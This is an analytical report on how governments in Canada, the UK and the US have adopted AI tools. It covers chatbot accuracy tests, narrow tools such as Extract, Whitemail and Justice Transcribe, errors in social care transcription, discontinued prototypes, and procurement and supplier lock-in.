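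The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, has cost more than C$18 million since 2018-19, mostly for salaries, according to documents the agency gave Parliament. Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, reports that people had asked it over 18 million questions in more than seven million conversations. It therefore cost about a dollar a question, or C$2.60 a conversation. A phone call takes an agent about 16 minutes, which would cost C$8 in wages alone even at C$30 an hour. Charlie was much cheaper than phone calls if each conversation replaced one. The agency believes that chatbot sessions prevent calls, but someone who gets a useless answer may phone anyway, and some of the conversations were just small talk.

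Canadians needed an alternative to the phone. In the 2024-25 financial year the agency received 32 million calls, and about 10 million of them reached an agent. People who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average, twice as long as the year before. The phone system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent. These figures come from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), which also tested the agency's answers.

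### Six questions for Charlie

Between February and May 2025 the auditors phoned the agency 167 times with general tax questions. Agents answered accurately 17 percent of the time on personal tax, 56 percent on benefits and 54 percent on business tax. The auditors also asked Charlie six questions, two from each area, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools, which the auditors did not name, answered five correctly.

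Six questions are too few to measure a chatbot's accuracy precisely. If Charlie and the other tools had been equally good, Charlie would have finished that far behind by chance about one time in eight. The agency told Parliament that Charlie's accuracy had at one stage been measured at 70 percent, and a chatbot that accurate would still get two or fewer of six questions right about 7 percent of the time. The audit gives reasonable grounds for suspecting that Charlie was poor, but it is weak evidence that Charlie was wrong two times in three.

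Auditor General Karen Hogan told MPs that Charlie held only general information about personal income tax, so it did poorly on business questions, according to a record of the hearing on openparliament.ca. Charlie may have failed some of the questions because it lacked the material. That doesn't excuse the score, since the agency offered the chatbot to people who had no way of knowing which subjects it covered.

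The human agents' 17 percent score covers personal tax alone, so it isn't directly comparable with Charlie's 33 percent, which covers all three areas. The plain average of the agents' three scores is 42 percent, slightly better than Charlie's.

The agents did far better on questions about a caller's own account, which make up about 80 percent of the calls they answer. In a sample of recorded calls, the auditors rated 93 percent of answers to these questions accurate for personal tax, 98 percent for benefits and 71 percent for business tax. No public chatbot at the agency could handle such questions. A chatbot can help only with general questions, but agents are weakest on those, which is a good argument for having one.

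It would not have done much about the queue, though. In the auditors' sample, 45 percent of the account questions were about problems with My Account, the agency's online portal. From October 2025 the agency let people who were locked out register again online, which it expected to prevent around 300,000 calls a year. It also kept or rehired about 1,250 agents. The share of calls answered rose from 37 percent in early summer to 70 percent in mid-September, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's briefing notes for its officials, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). Like the text message in the imagined benefits office, these remedies came from finding out why people were calling.

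### The replacement

The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the audit's findings but pointed out that its own reviews of calls put accuracy at 94 percent. The Auditor General's recommendations on accuracy concerned the agents, for whom accurate and complete answers counted for only 9 percent of a performance score, and did not mention Charlie. The agency was already moving to a chatbot that uses generative AI. This version answered 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025, and in November the agency expanded its source material from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000.

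Nardi reports that the agency told Parliament the new chatbot had been right about 90 percent of the time in tests before release. That is a big improvement on both Charlie and the agents' answers to the auditors' general questions. If the rate held in live use, however, the chatbot would have answered about 150,000 of 1.5 million questions wrongly in five months.

Nobody knows whether the chatbot's accuracy held. The Canada Revenue Agency said it could not determine the exact number of correct answers without reviewing every transcript. But a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would estimate the share of correct answers to within about two percentage points. The agency already has staff who check the quality of more than 130,000 recorded calls a year, so reviewing the sample would add less than 1 percent to their work.

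In CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), some AI experts called it risky for the agency to turn to AI while its human agents were struggling to give accurate information. A good chatbot could help the public before the agency has retrained thousands of people, but while building it the agency would still need staff who know the right answers and can check the chatbot's.

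### A test that others can read

The Canadian Digital Service, which builds online services for federal departments, has published a much better test. For 19 days in June and July 2025, it tried out a chatbot called AI Answers, which people could ask about any federal service. The chatbot ran a new search of government websites for each question, gave a short answer with a link, and blocked questions that contained personal information.

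Experts working with the departments then checked the answers to 800 of the questions people had asked. They rated 95 percent of the English answers and 94 percent of the French ones accurate and found none harmful, according to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025). Accuracy was lower in the 19 other languages people used, and the service published that too. The service also learned that very short questions needed different handling, and departments began to correct gaps and errors that the questions had exposed on their web pages.

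| Who answered | Who tested | Number of questions | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, general personal tax questions | Office of the Auditor General of Canada | Part of 167 calls | 17% |
| Agents, general benefits questions | Office of the Auditor General of Canada | Part of 167 calls | 56% |
| Agents, general business tax questions | Office of the Auditor General of Canada | Part of 167 calls | 54% |
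| Charlie | Office of the Auditor General of Canada | 6 | 2 |
| Other public AI tools | Office of the Auditor General of Canada | 6 | 5 |
| Generative chatbot, before release | Canada Revenue Agency, as reported by Nardi | Not stated | About 90% |
| AI Answers | Canadian Digital Service | 800 | 95% in English, 94% in French |

These percentages come from different questions, so they do not give a precise ranking of the tools. They suggest, though, that a language model with good source pages can answer general questions better than an overloaded call centre. AI Answers used GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best models, so a chatbot built today should do better. New York's chatbot dates from 2023, so its failures are poor evidence about current technology.

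The Canadian Digital Service evaluated its own chatbot, AI Answers, and the 1,227 sessions in its trial are few compared with the millions of chats at the tax agency. Still, it tested answers to real users' questions on a small scale and published the results. AI Answers is the only chatbot here with a published accuracy test of any size. The only accuracy figure for the tax agency's current chatbot is a single percentage, with no list of questions or explanation of how the answers were marked. New York published nothing comparable for a chatbot that it ran for more than two years.

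A chatbot can be accurate on average and still make serious mistakes. A wrong office address wastes an afternoon, while a wrong filing deadline can cost hundreds of dollars. A tax agency would do better to measure accuracy separately on questions where mistakes are expensive, and to decide before launch what error rate on them would require taking the chatbot offline. In both New York and Canada, the organisation that ran the chatbot also decided whether to keep it. Without a shutdown rule set in advance, New York's mayor, who had promised the best chatbot system "on the globe", had a strong incentive to wait for the next improvement rather than shut it down.

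### Who pays for a wrong answer

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on the site, including the chatbot. A few weeks later Kim said of the case, "That can't happen to government", according to THE CITY. He meant that a government must not lose the public's trust in that way.

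The ruling does not transfer easily to a government. An airline can choose to honour a refund it promised by mistake, but a city's chatbot cannot change employment law. If a restaurant owner keeps part of the tips on the chatbot's advice, the workers can still claim the money, and the owner has to pay. Until then, the loss falls on waiters who never used the chatbot. New York's courts have been strict even about mistakes in formal decisions. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city revoke a building permit that its officials had issued in error, and 12 floors eventually came down.

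A Canadian taxpayer who files incorrectly after bad advice from the agency's call centre has no legal recourse, the tax lawyer David Rotfleisch told CJME. However, the agency may cancel penalties and interest that resulted from incorrect information it provided, and it decides each request individually. If a chatbot's wrong answer leads someone to claim a deduction she isn't entitled to and underpay by C$2,000, she still owes the C$2,000 but can ask the agency to waive the penalties and interest. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify for a credit, there are no penalties to waive, and she may never learn of the mistake.

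She would also need to prove what the chatbot told her. The Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* web page says the agency keeps transcripts of chats with human agents but does not store a user's chat history with the virtual assistant, so a careful taxpayer would take a screenshot. The page also tells people to use the assistant's information "at your own risk".

That warning is accurate, but it leaves the cost of errors with the people least able to spot them, and any calculation of what the chatbot saves omits that cost. The agency could promise to waive penalties and interest for anyone who followed its chatbot in good faith, and let users save an official copy of the conversation. If the chatbot really is right nine times out of ten, the promise should be affordable. The agency could also learn from the claims which answers were wrong.

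## Tools built for one known task

Some government tools have a much narrower job than a public chatbot, which must handle whatever people type. David Black, the senior official who complained to Bowie about ministers' vague enthusiasm, thinks AI works best in specific, limited uses. He cited Whitemail, which picks out letters from benefit claimants who may be at risk, and Extract, which turns old planning documents into data. Bowie added Justice Transcribe, which takes notes in probation meetings, and Assist, which helps government press officers write. Each tool took over or supplemented work that staff already did. Bowie chose them as success stories, so they aren't evidence of how often narrow tools succeed, but they do show how much officials can measure when they know the task in advance.

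### Turning old planning maps into data

English councils hold an estimated 190,000 to 240,000 documents that restrict what people may do with land through conservation areas, tree protection, and Article 4 directions. An Article 4 direction withdraws the right to make certain changes without planning permission. Many of the documents are scans of old paper maps, and only 20 to 25 percent are on the national Planning Data Platform. Adding one by hand takes between 15 minutes and two hours, because somebody has to type in the details and redraw the boundary on a digital map.

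The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government team of AI engineers, built Extract with the housing ministry. According to MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2025), a post on the ministry's blog, i.AI set measurable objectives at the start and paired old documents with their modern digital versions so it could score every model it tried. Extract finds the map in a document, uses landmarks to match it to a modern map, and traces the shapes drawn on the old one. A council officer then checks each part against the original and corrects it before publishing the record.

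i.AI's *Extract evaluation* (2026) tested the tool on 413 documents that councils had already digitised. It counted a boundary as good if it overlapped the official one by at least 80 percent, measured as the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together. If each shape covers 100 hectares and they share 90, the overlap is 90 out of 110, or 82 percent, so a draft could pass with ten hectares in the wrong place. For tree orders, at least 80 percent of the trees and zones had to be roughly in the right place.

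| Document | Estimated number in England | Already on the platform | Drafts with a good map | Good in all three test runs | Poor in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation areas | About 12,000 | 86–88% | 81–89% | 79% | 12% |
| Article 4 directions | 9,000–16,000 | 18–30% | 40–58% | 39% | 42% |
| Tree preservation orders | 175,000–215,000 | 16–20% | 58–72% | 56% | 26% |

Extract did best on conservation areas, but councils have already put most of those on the platform. The remaining work is mostly tree orders, so i.AI's overall estimate that about two thirds of drafts will need only minor edits is close to the figure for trees alone. The documents still on paper may also be harder to read than the ones in the test. i.AI concluded that Extract was "not suitable to be an automated solution". However, Extract recorded the date of a tree order correctly in 93 percent of cases, against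 66 percent for the existing records, in which people had often left the date blank.

When a draft was good, officers finished checking it in 5 to 20 minutes, saving 60 to 80 percent of the usual time. i.AI assumed that a poor draft saved nothing, so it took two thirds of a 75 percent saving to estimate an overall saving of around half. A council with about 600 documents would need 260 hours instead of 515. i.AI had low confidence in these figures because it had watched only a few users under test conditions and had not timed the harder corrections.

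The government's press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), gives an expected saving of around 255 hours for the average council in digitising documents. That is about seven weeks of one person's work, and a council saves it only once. Despite the headline, i.AI did not measure whether councils decide planning applications any faster.

### Letters that nobody had sorted

The Department for Work and Pensions uses the term "whitemail" for letters that don't match any of its forms. In its slides, the department put the number at eight million a year. A letter that mentions suicide could sit in the same pile as a change of address, and the department warned in the slides that staff might not reach the most vulnerable claimants in time.

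*Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official transparency record, describes two tools that read letters sent to the Department for Work and Pensions, about 25,000 a day. The developers were mostly from the consultancy Accenture. One tool labels letters by subject. The other looks for signs of risk, such as self-harm, domestic abuse or financial hardship. This second tool uses BART, a 2019 language model much smaller than those behind current chatbots. The software turns each risk into a statement, such as "this person may be thinking of suicide", and BART estimates whether the letter supports it. Letters that score above a threshold go on a daily list. An analytics team assesses the list and passes it to staff, who decide whether to step in. The tool does not affect benefit payments, and ordinary casework continues as before.

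Black likes Whitemail because a false alarm does little harm and finding someone in crisis can help them a great deal, which is a good reason to set the threshold low. The department also considered a simple search for patterns of words, which does not need a language model, but it has not published how well that search did.

The testing was thin. Before launch, the developers used at least 15 invented letters for each theme, some public examples, and two real letters with the personal details removed. Staff then reviewed the output daily in a controlled live setting and adjusted the thresholds. The department reports stable performance but gives no accuracy figures. The Big Issue reported that Mel Stride, then the minister in charge, claimed the technology "massively outperforms human beings", but nobody outside the department can check that.

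Staff who review the list each day also can't see which letters the tool missed. Suppose that 250 of a day's 25,000 letters come from people at risk, and the tool flags 200 of them along with 300 others. The reviewers read 500 letters and find that 300 are false alarms, but they never see the 50 letters the tool missed. To estimate how many it misses, somebody would have to read a random sample of the unflagged letters. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about two of the missed ones, so the department would need to read several thousand, perhaps over a few months. This would be worth the effort, because staff who trust the list may read the remaining letters less carefully, which could leave a claimant the tool missed worse off than before the tool existed.

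### Ten minutes a meeting

Probation officers must keep a record of their meetings with the people they supervise. The Ministry of Justice built Justice Transcribe to record and summarise these meetings, so officers can look at the person instead of their notes. The Law Gazette reported that the ministry first planned to give it to 1,000 officers. By June 2026 every probation officer in England and Wales had it, according to a government press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*.

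Bowie reports that between October 2025 and February 2026 the tool summarised more than 150,000 meetings and saved over 25,000 hours. The number of meetings comes from usage records, but nobody measured the hours. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) explains that officials multiplied 150,000 meetings by an assumed ten minutes each. They called the result "an illustrative estimate only" because it did not account for the length and type of the meetings, how officers used the tool, or the quality of the summaries.

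Later statements were less careful. According to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*, the ministry told Parliament that 800,000 meetings represented around 130,000 hours saved, and it has separately reported savings of more than 160,000 hours. By 29 July the official total was 1.2 million meetings and 200,000 hours. The ministry still assumed a saving of ten minutes per meeting and still printed the warning beside the figure. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe report* (2026) forecasts savings of 450,000 hours a year, using a model that also depends on an assumed saving per meeting.

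If the tool really saves five minutes, the 200,000 hours become 100,000. If officers spend ten minutes correcting each summary, and the ten-minute assumption left that out, the tool saves no time. The ministry could find out by timing a few hundred write-ups, half of them with the tool and half without. The growth in use is better evidence that officers find it helpful. They used it for 150,000 meetings in the first four months and for more than a million in the next five and a half, although the ministry also gave it to more people over that time.

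The officer who held the meeting is the obvious person to catch a mistake in the summary, but the Ministry of Justice's figures don't include how often officers make corrections. The ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a web page that tracks its AI projects, listed the tool's transparency record as still in progress. The research head Robin Moore, introducing a paper on AI in probation by McClory-Tiarks (2026), recommended requiring the service to use a decision tool before adopting AI, and setting up a review process that could lead to withdrawal if harm emerges.

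Some tools should be judged on something other than the time they save. In March 2026 Sarah Sackman, a justice minister, told MPs that the main reason for transcribing court hearings was to make justice more open, according to Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026). Her department had published no estimate of time saved. For open justice, accurate transcripts that the public can get matter far more than time saved.

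### A writing tool for press officers

In 2023, the Government Communication Service, the professional body for the government's press and campaign staff, was preparing a review of new technology. Many members said they lacked time and spent much of it on first drafts, according to *Introducing Assist*. In response, the service's own data team built Assist, an AI tool, with help from four outside suppliers. It offers more than 50 ready-made prompts for common communications tasks and can base its answers on the service's guidance. About 6,500 people can use it, but they must first complete a training course and are responsible for checking anything they use.

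It is a stretch to say Assist was built for one task, since its makers describe it in Government Communications' *The people factor* as the government's first approved "general purpose" AI tool. They narrowed the group of users instead, and belonged to that group themselves. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government thinks Assist works because of this narrower audience, the compulsory training and the attention to human error. The team also had to learn what users needed. The *GCS Co-Pilot alpha assessment report*, published under the tool's earlier name, rated the project amber for understanding users. In April 2025 another panel rated it green on every point and praised the team for keeping to an achievable scope, according to *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)*.

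Users of Assist save around three hours a week on average, and 98 percent find it useful, according to the Cabinet Office's transparency record for the tool. Three hours a week is 36 minutes a day, more than the 26 that civil servants reported for Microsoft Copilot, but both figures are users' own estimates. The two surveys of Assist's trial versions drew 334 and 278 responses, probably from some of the keener users.

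The team chose between three language models on quality and cost, but its record lists no alternatives without AI, such as better templates or fewer communications plans. It also doesn't compare Assist with a general office assistant. Nobody has shown that government campaigns have improved, or that press officers would have done worse with Copilot.

### The same task in social work

Social workers have to write up their visits, much as probation officers write up their meetings, and many councils now give them AI tools for this specific task, which transcribe and summarise the conversation. Keir Starmer claimed as prime minister that AI tools could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*.

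In a study published in February 2026, the institute found that 85 local authorities were using AI transcription tools in social care. It interviewed 39 social workers in 17 authorities, along with senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools. CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on social care, notes that the interviews took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Almost all the social workers said the tools brought meaningful benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*.

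They also described serious mistakes. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, reports from the study that false details and "gibberish" had got into people's records, including mistaken warnings that someone was thinking of suicide. Interviews can't show how common these errors are. But a false alarm does far more harm in a care record than in Whitemail, where somebody reads the letter and dismisses it. The next social worker may take the warning as fact and make decisions about a family because of it.

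Human checking was supposed to prevent this, but Parker mentions significant differences in the time people spent checking transcripts. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers accepted full responsibility for the documents but disagreed about how reliable the tools were. It also describes many parallels with probation. If it is right about those, Justice Transcribe may have the same problem.

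Checking is also harder in this work. A planning officer can compare Extract's map with the original in minutes, but a social worker checking the summary of a one-hour visit has to rely on her memory and perhaps a recording that takes an hour to play. She will probably read the summary quickly and fix anything that looks wrong. She is less likely to notice an omission, such as a child's remark that seemed minor at the time.

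The councils could have found these problems if they had looked for them. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, their evaluations focused more on efficiency than on the people receiving care, and the institute called current approaches "limited and light-touch". A council that measures the time saved but not the errors in its records will conclude that the tool works.

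The public seems to care more about whether a human checks an AI note-taker's output than about the use of AI. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026) presents a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England. According to slides from the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, respondents were quite happy with a digital note-taker if a human checked its output, but strongly disliked one without a check, especially in social care.

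The housing ministry is building its own transcription tool for councils, starting with housing officers. It plans continuous automated tests of accuracy, summary quality and bias, according to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026). These tests could catch faults that individual officers miss, especially if the ministry publishes the results.

### Prototypes the government dropped

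Toth (2025) reports in *AI use for welfare system in doubt* that the Department for Work and Pensions had shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes by January 2025. They included A-cubed, which helped job centre staff find guidance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and Aigent, which was meant to speed up disability payments. Two months earlier, the department had presented both as examples of what AI could do.

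Andrew Western, a minister in the department, had already told Parliament in December 2024 why A-cubed was dropped. He described it as a successful feasibility test, and said the department had used what it learned to build a new tool, DWP Ask. He said discontinuing the original was "standard practice", according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024). This is a good reason to drop a prototype, but he gave no test results, and his answer did not cover Aigent or the others.

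The government dropped more in 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) lists four:

- Redbox, which summarised documents and helped officials prepare briefings
- Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates
- Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice
- Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, said that several of the tools had been superseded by widely available products. This clearly fits Redbox, a general chat tool. According to *Insights*, i.AI's list of publications, i.AI had already decided to retire Redbox after it had served more than 6,000 civil servants. The explanation fits Caddy and Medguard less clearly, because each had specific users and a specific job. Parlex had a narrow task too, and the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*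 had said in an entry for November 2025 that tools like it had the potential to save "1000s of hours".

Murray kept Extract and Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations. Consult had been through several published evaluations. In one, 125 reviewers checked its work on a consultation about disability benefits and left its suggested themes unchanged for 73 percent of responses. They spent about 19 seconds on each response. In another, officials found the main themes faster but still had to read all 800 responses to write their report.

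### Why some tools lasted

Extract and Consult are easier to check than most of the other tools because a reviewer can compare their output with a document that still exists. There is a correct answer, or at least one that people can argue about, so the developers could measure their progress. Whitemail's developers had much weaker tests, but the tool can tolerate more mistakes because it only adds letters to a list that people read. Social care notes are hard to check, and a mistake in them can affect someone for years.

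It also helps to involve people who know the work. Press officers could tell the Assist team which drafts took up their time, and the housing ministry knew what format a planning record had to be in. An engineer working alone could easily have built a tool that summarised planning documents well but left out the map.

It also matters what remains after a tool has done its job. Black calls Extract "AI as infrastructure rather than AI as shortcut". If the government closed it, councils would keep every record they had made with it. A Redbox summary had mostly served its purpose once somebody had read it, so there was little reason to keep paying for Redbox when a commercial product could write equally good summaries. The same could happen to Assist, whose lasting asset is probably its collection of prompts and guidance. But mistakes in a lasting output also remain, as the care records show.

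These explanations fit a handful of tools, some of them very new, and other explanations could fit a different handful. Caddy had known users and a bounded task but still closed when ministers moved the engineers to other work, so a tool can lose its funding even when it does its job.

### Waste, or a trial system at work

If nine out of ten prototypes survived, the government would probably be testing only safe ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that a prototype costs £200,000, a national rollout costs £5 million, and two ideas in ten work. Building ten prototypes and rolling out two would cost £12 million. Rolling out all ten ideas untested would cost £50 million, £40 million of it for tools that don't work. Rollouts usually cost far more than prototypes, so testing ideas and dropping most of them can be cheaper than rolling them all out.

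In *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025), the Government Digital Service promised to "quickly halt underperforming projects". This approach only works if officials halt projects for the right reason and share what they learned. The Department for Business and Trade has completed more than a dozen short experiments, and Love's *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments* (2026) gives general lessons from them. Murray said findings from the closed i.AI pilots would go on a shared website, the AI Knowledge Hub.

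The public record on the welfare prototypes is too thin to judge them. A-cubed looks like a successful trial, since it led to a successor. Aigent may have failed a fair test, run out of money, or depended on old systems that nobody could change. A short note on each prototype, giving the question it tested, the result and the reason for stopping, would have made this clear with very little effort.

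Some pilots never produce a clear result. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) acknowledges that, a year into the programme, moving beyond pilots had been slow and expensive, and teams had often struggled to show early evidence of value. Such evidence is hard to gather without a baseline.

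## How purchasing and funding bring AI in before a need is stated

Officials built Extract because councils had old maps to digitise, but many other AI tools enter government without a specific task. A supplier offers a very low price, a software renewal includes AI, ministers sign an agreement to look for uses, or a funder sets money aside for AI projects. An official can accept any of these without writing down what the tool is for.

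### A dollar per agency

Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates common purchases for the whole US federal government. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, would be available for a year at $1 per agency. Agencies had previously paid $191 a year per user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Later that month GSA (2025) announced a package of Google's Gemini tools at $0.47 per agency. Anthropic's Claude cost $1.

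An agency paying $191 per person for ChatGPT had to decide how many people needed it, and so had some reason to ask what they would do with it. When the price is $1 for everyone, answering those questions costs more than the purchase.

The first deals were due to end on 30 September 2026. A month earlier, nobody had said publicly what would follow, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Carahsoft, a government IT distributor, warned on its Gemini page that customers would have to renew at a per-user price. The suppliers ended up taking different approaches.

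| Tool | Price in 2025 | What happened in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | From 1 October, no licence fee and half-price usage until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 (accounts differ on whether per agency or per user) | Extended to the end of October, then 40% off usage with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | Extended twice, now until 28 February 2027 |

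*Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports an extension that leaves agencies without a long-term price. ChatGPT's terms are the most settled. According to *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), the licence fee OpenAI is waiving is normally $15 per user a month, or $1.8 million a year for an agency with 10,000 staff. OpenAI has also opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which brings the eligible workforce to about 23 million.

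Suppliers now charge agencies by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, for everything the model reads and writes. GSA likes this because the price follows actual use. But customers find the bill hard to predict, as *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) explains, and the analyst firm Forrester warns that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of it.

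Suppose an agency has 10,000 users. Of these, 9,900 ask occasional questions and use $5 of tokens each a month, and 100 run agents all day and use $500 each. The light users cost $49,500 a month in total and the heavy users $50,000. If another 200 people start running agents all day, the monthly bill doubles to nearly $200,000. An agency that knows what the agents are for can decide whether each is worth $500 a month. If it handed out accounts without deciding what they were for, it must either pay the bill or cap everyone's use, including the uses that are worth the money.

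### Copilot in the Office subscription

Some British departments got Microsoft's Copilot through software they already subscribed to. Bowie reports that Microsoft bundled it into existing Office subscriptions and raised the price by roughly 6 percent for UK government customers. The figure appears in her account of the views of David Black, the pseudonymous senior official. It is only a rough guide, because she cites no contract and does not say which version of Copilot the price covers.

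If an Office subscription cost £400 a year, a 6 percent rise would add £24 per person. No manager writes a business case for £24, and a user whose time is valued at £30 an hour would recover it by saving 48 minutes a year. Across roughly 520,000 civil servants, the rise would come to about £12.5 million a year, which would ordinarily warrant a business case.

Bundling also hides the larger costs, which are training and checking. In the earlier calculation of what a licence has to save, these came to £700 a person, more than twice the assumed price of the licence. Bundling makes the licence cheaper but doesn't reduce the £700. Once a department has paid the increase, it can't recover the money by leaving Copilot switched off, so even a sceptical manager has little reason not to turn it on. Black thinks the evidence that Copilot repays its cost is poor, and that free tools do much the same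 job.

Convenience also shaped Australia's trial, where officials chose Copilot partly because existing contracts with Microsoft already covered it. Buying from a supplier whose security a department has already checked saves months of work, but it also favours whatever that supplier sells.

### Agreements with nothing to buy

The UK government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Neither is legally binding. In the second, the government and OpenAI agreed to look for uses for advanced models in government and business, exchange technical information about the models' capabilities and security risks, and explore investment in British AI infrastructure. The agreement includes no promise by the government to buy anything or by OpenAI to provide a particular service.

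A memorandum therefore costs little and, at least formally, leaves later purchases open to competition. It may also give officials an early view of models they will have to regulate as well as use. But it starts the search for uses with one company's product. If that company's staff spend a year with officials finding tasks that suit its models, the company will understand the eventual tender much better than its rivals, and may have shaped what officials think to ask for.

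The Ministry of Justice has its own memorandum with OpenAI. Jack Perschke, who sells departments a way to connect models from several suppliers, called it an example of exactly the wrong approach. He told Bowie that a department should ask not only where the data is stored but also whether it can change or replace the model, and what happens if the price spikes or "geopolitics shift". His business depends on departments worrying about this, but the questions are good, and a department can only answer them about a particular piece of work.

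### Money set aside for AI

Funders can also use grants to choose the solution in advance. In summer 2025, the Public Benefit Innovation Fund, run by the American nonprofit Center for Civic Futures, invited proposals to improve access to public benefits such as food assistance. A copy of the call on the grants site Granted AI begins with a real problem. States had to apply new benefit rules with less money and time, often on outdated systems, and families risked losing food or health cover. The fund would back teams building "emerging technologies—especially AI".

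That wording does not exclude other ideas, and the money is philanthropic, so no government rule required anyone to apply. In practice, the fund strongly favored AI. Opportunities for Youth (2025) lists "Responsible AI" among the selection criteria, a requirement that an applicant without any AI would struggle to meet. The center received more than 400 responses to its call and awarded $8.5 million to eight projects. StateScoop describes the purpose of the money as speeding up AI projects.

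The cheapest remedy for the imagined benefits office was a text message telling people that their claim had arrived. Text messages are not an emerging technology, so the office would have a much better chance of a grant if it proposed the drafting tool instead. With budgets tight, officials acting in good faith would write up the drafting tool and leave the text message for later.

The fund can fairly reply that states already pay for ordinary improvements and seldom have money to try new technology. The fund later offered up to $10 million, in awards of $150,000 to $2 million, and presented the money as a way to test tools before governments use them, according to Route Fifty's *Nonprofit puts up $10M to help agencies test AI tools* (2026). Grants for testing are much safer than grants for rollout, as long as a state can report that the text message worked better and still get its next grant.

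### What a tender needs in order to work

Government buyers normally protect themselves with a specification, a competition and an acceptance test, all of which require the product to have a stated purpose.

A specification states what the supplier must deliver. The benefits office might ask for a tool that drafts replies to letters about one form, with no more than one draft in ten needing correction. Several suppliers compete, and the office can compare a bid of £80,000 with one of £120,000 because both suppliers promise the same result. Before paying, the office tests the tool on 500 old letters that it has kept back and whose correct replies it knows, and refuses delivery if more than 50 drafts need correcting.

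Now suppose the office asks for "an AI assistant for staff". Every chatbot on the market meets that specification, so bidders can compete only on reputation and price per account. A small company with an excellent letter-drafting tool loses to a large one charging a dollar an account. At the acceptance test, the office can check little more than whether staff can log in.

A very low price damages competition even when the buyer is careful. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, notes that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing, warns against prices set below cost to win a customer. The supplier can recover the loss later, when the customer finds it hard to leave.

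Specifications can also cause problems. Perschke blames a "procurement death spiral" for costly one-off builds, and a full tender for every small use would be unreasonable. But an agency can state a need briefly. The Pentagon describes its drone problem to companies in two pages, and the benefits office could describe what it needs for its letters in one.

### Lock-in

The longer staff use a tool, the harder it is for an agency to leave it, because data accumulates in the supplier's format, other systems connect to the tool, and people build their working habits around it. Tillipman thinks the OneGov deals may not technically lock agencies into a single product, but that habits alone make it hard to switch. She said she would weep if she had to delete her own Claude account and the projects in it. When the discounted pricing ends, an agency that wants to leave has to undo months of dependence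 as well as pay for a replacement.

In Britain, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in June 2026 that the public sector depended on a few large suppliers, including Microsoft, the data analysis software company Palantir, and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It thought the government was "worryingly comfortable" with this. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* (2026) gives the committee's main example of failed competition, a ten-year, £472 million contract with the tax authority for which AWS was the only bidder. The committee also wanted to know why the Ministry of Defence had awarded Palantir £240 million of work without a competitive tender.

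These contracts cover far more than AI, and a sole bidder does not prove lock-in, since rivals may have stayed away for other reasons. But they illustrate the position a department can reach when switching supplier would cost more than any competitor could save it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for a strategy with targets for using more suppliers, and a "period of over-correction" towards British ones. It reports that the government's promised strategy will concentrate on building up the government's own staff and using open standards, which let one company's software read another's data. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, told Computer Weekly he would be surprised if more than a handful of the committee's recommendations became policy.

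### The break clause in the NHS contract

The committee was most concerned about Palantir, especially its contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital data across the health service in England. Unlike the cheap chatbots, the platform was bought through an open tender to meet needs that NHS England had defined, so it is a useful test of whether buying this way prevents lock-in.

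NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes the precautions. In November 2023 a consortium led by Palantir won the contract, which began in March 2024. It can last seven years and cost up to £330 million, but NHS England committed to only the first three years, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. Hospitals' own patient records stay outside the platform. The NHS can export its data at any time and owns the data model it commissioned, and the contract includes terms for moving to another supplier. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the product the platform is built on.

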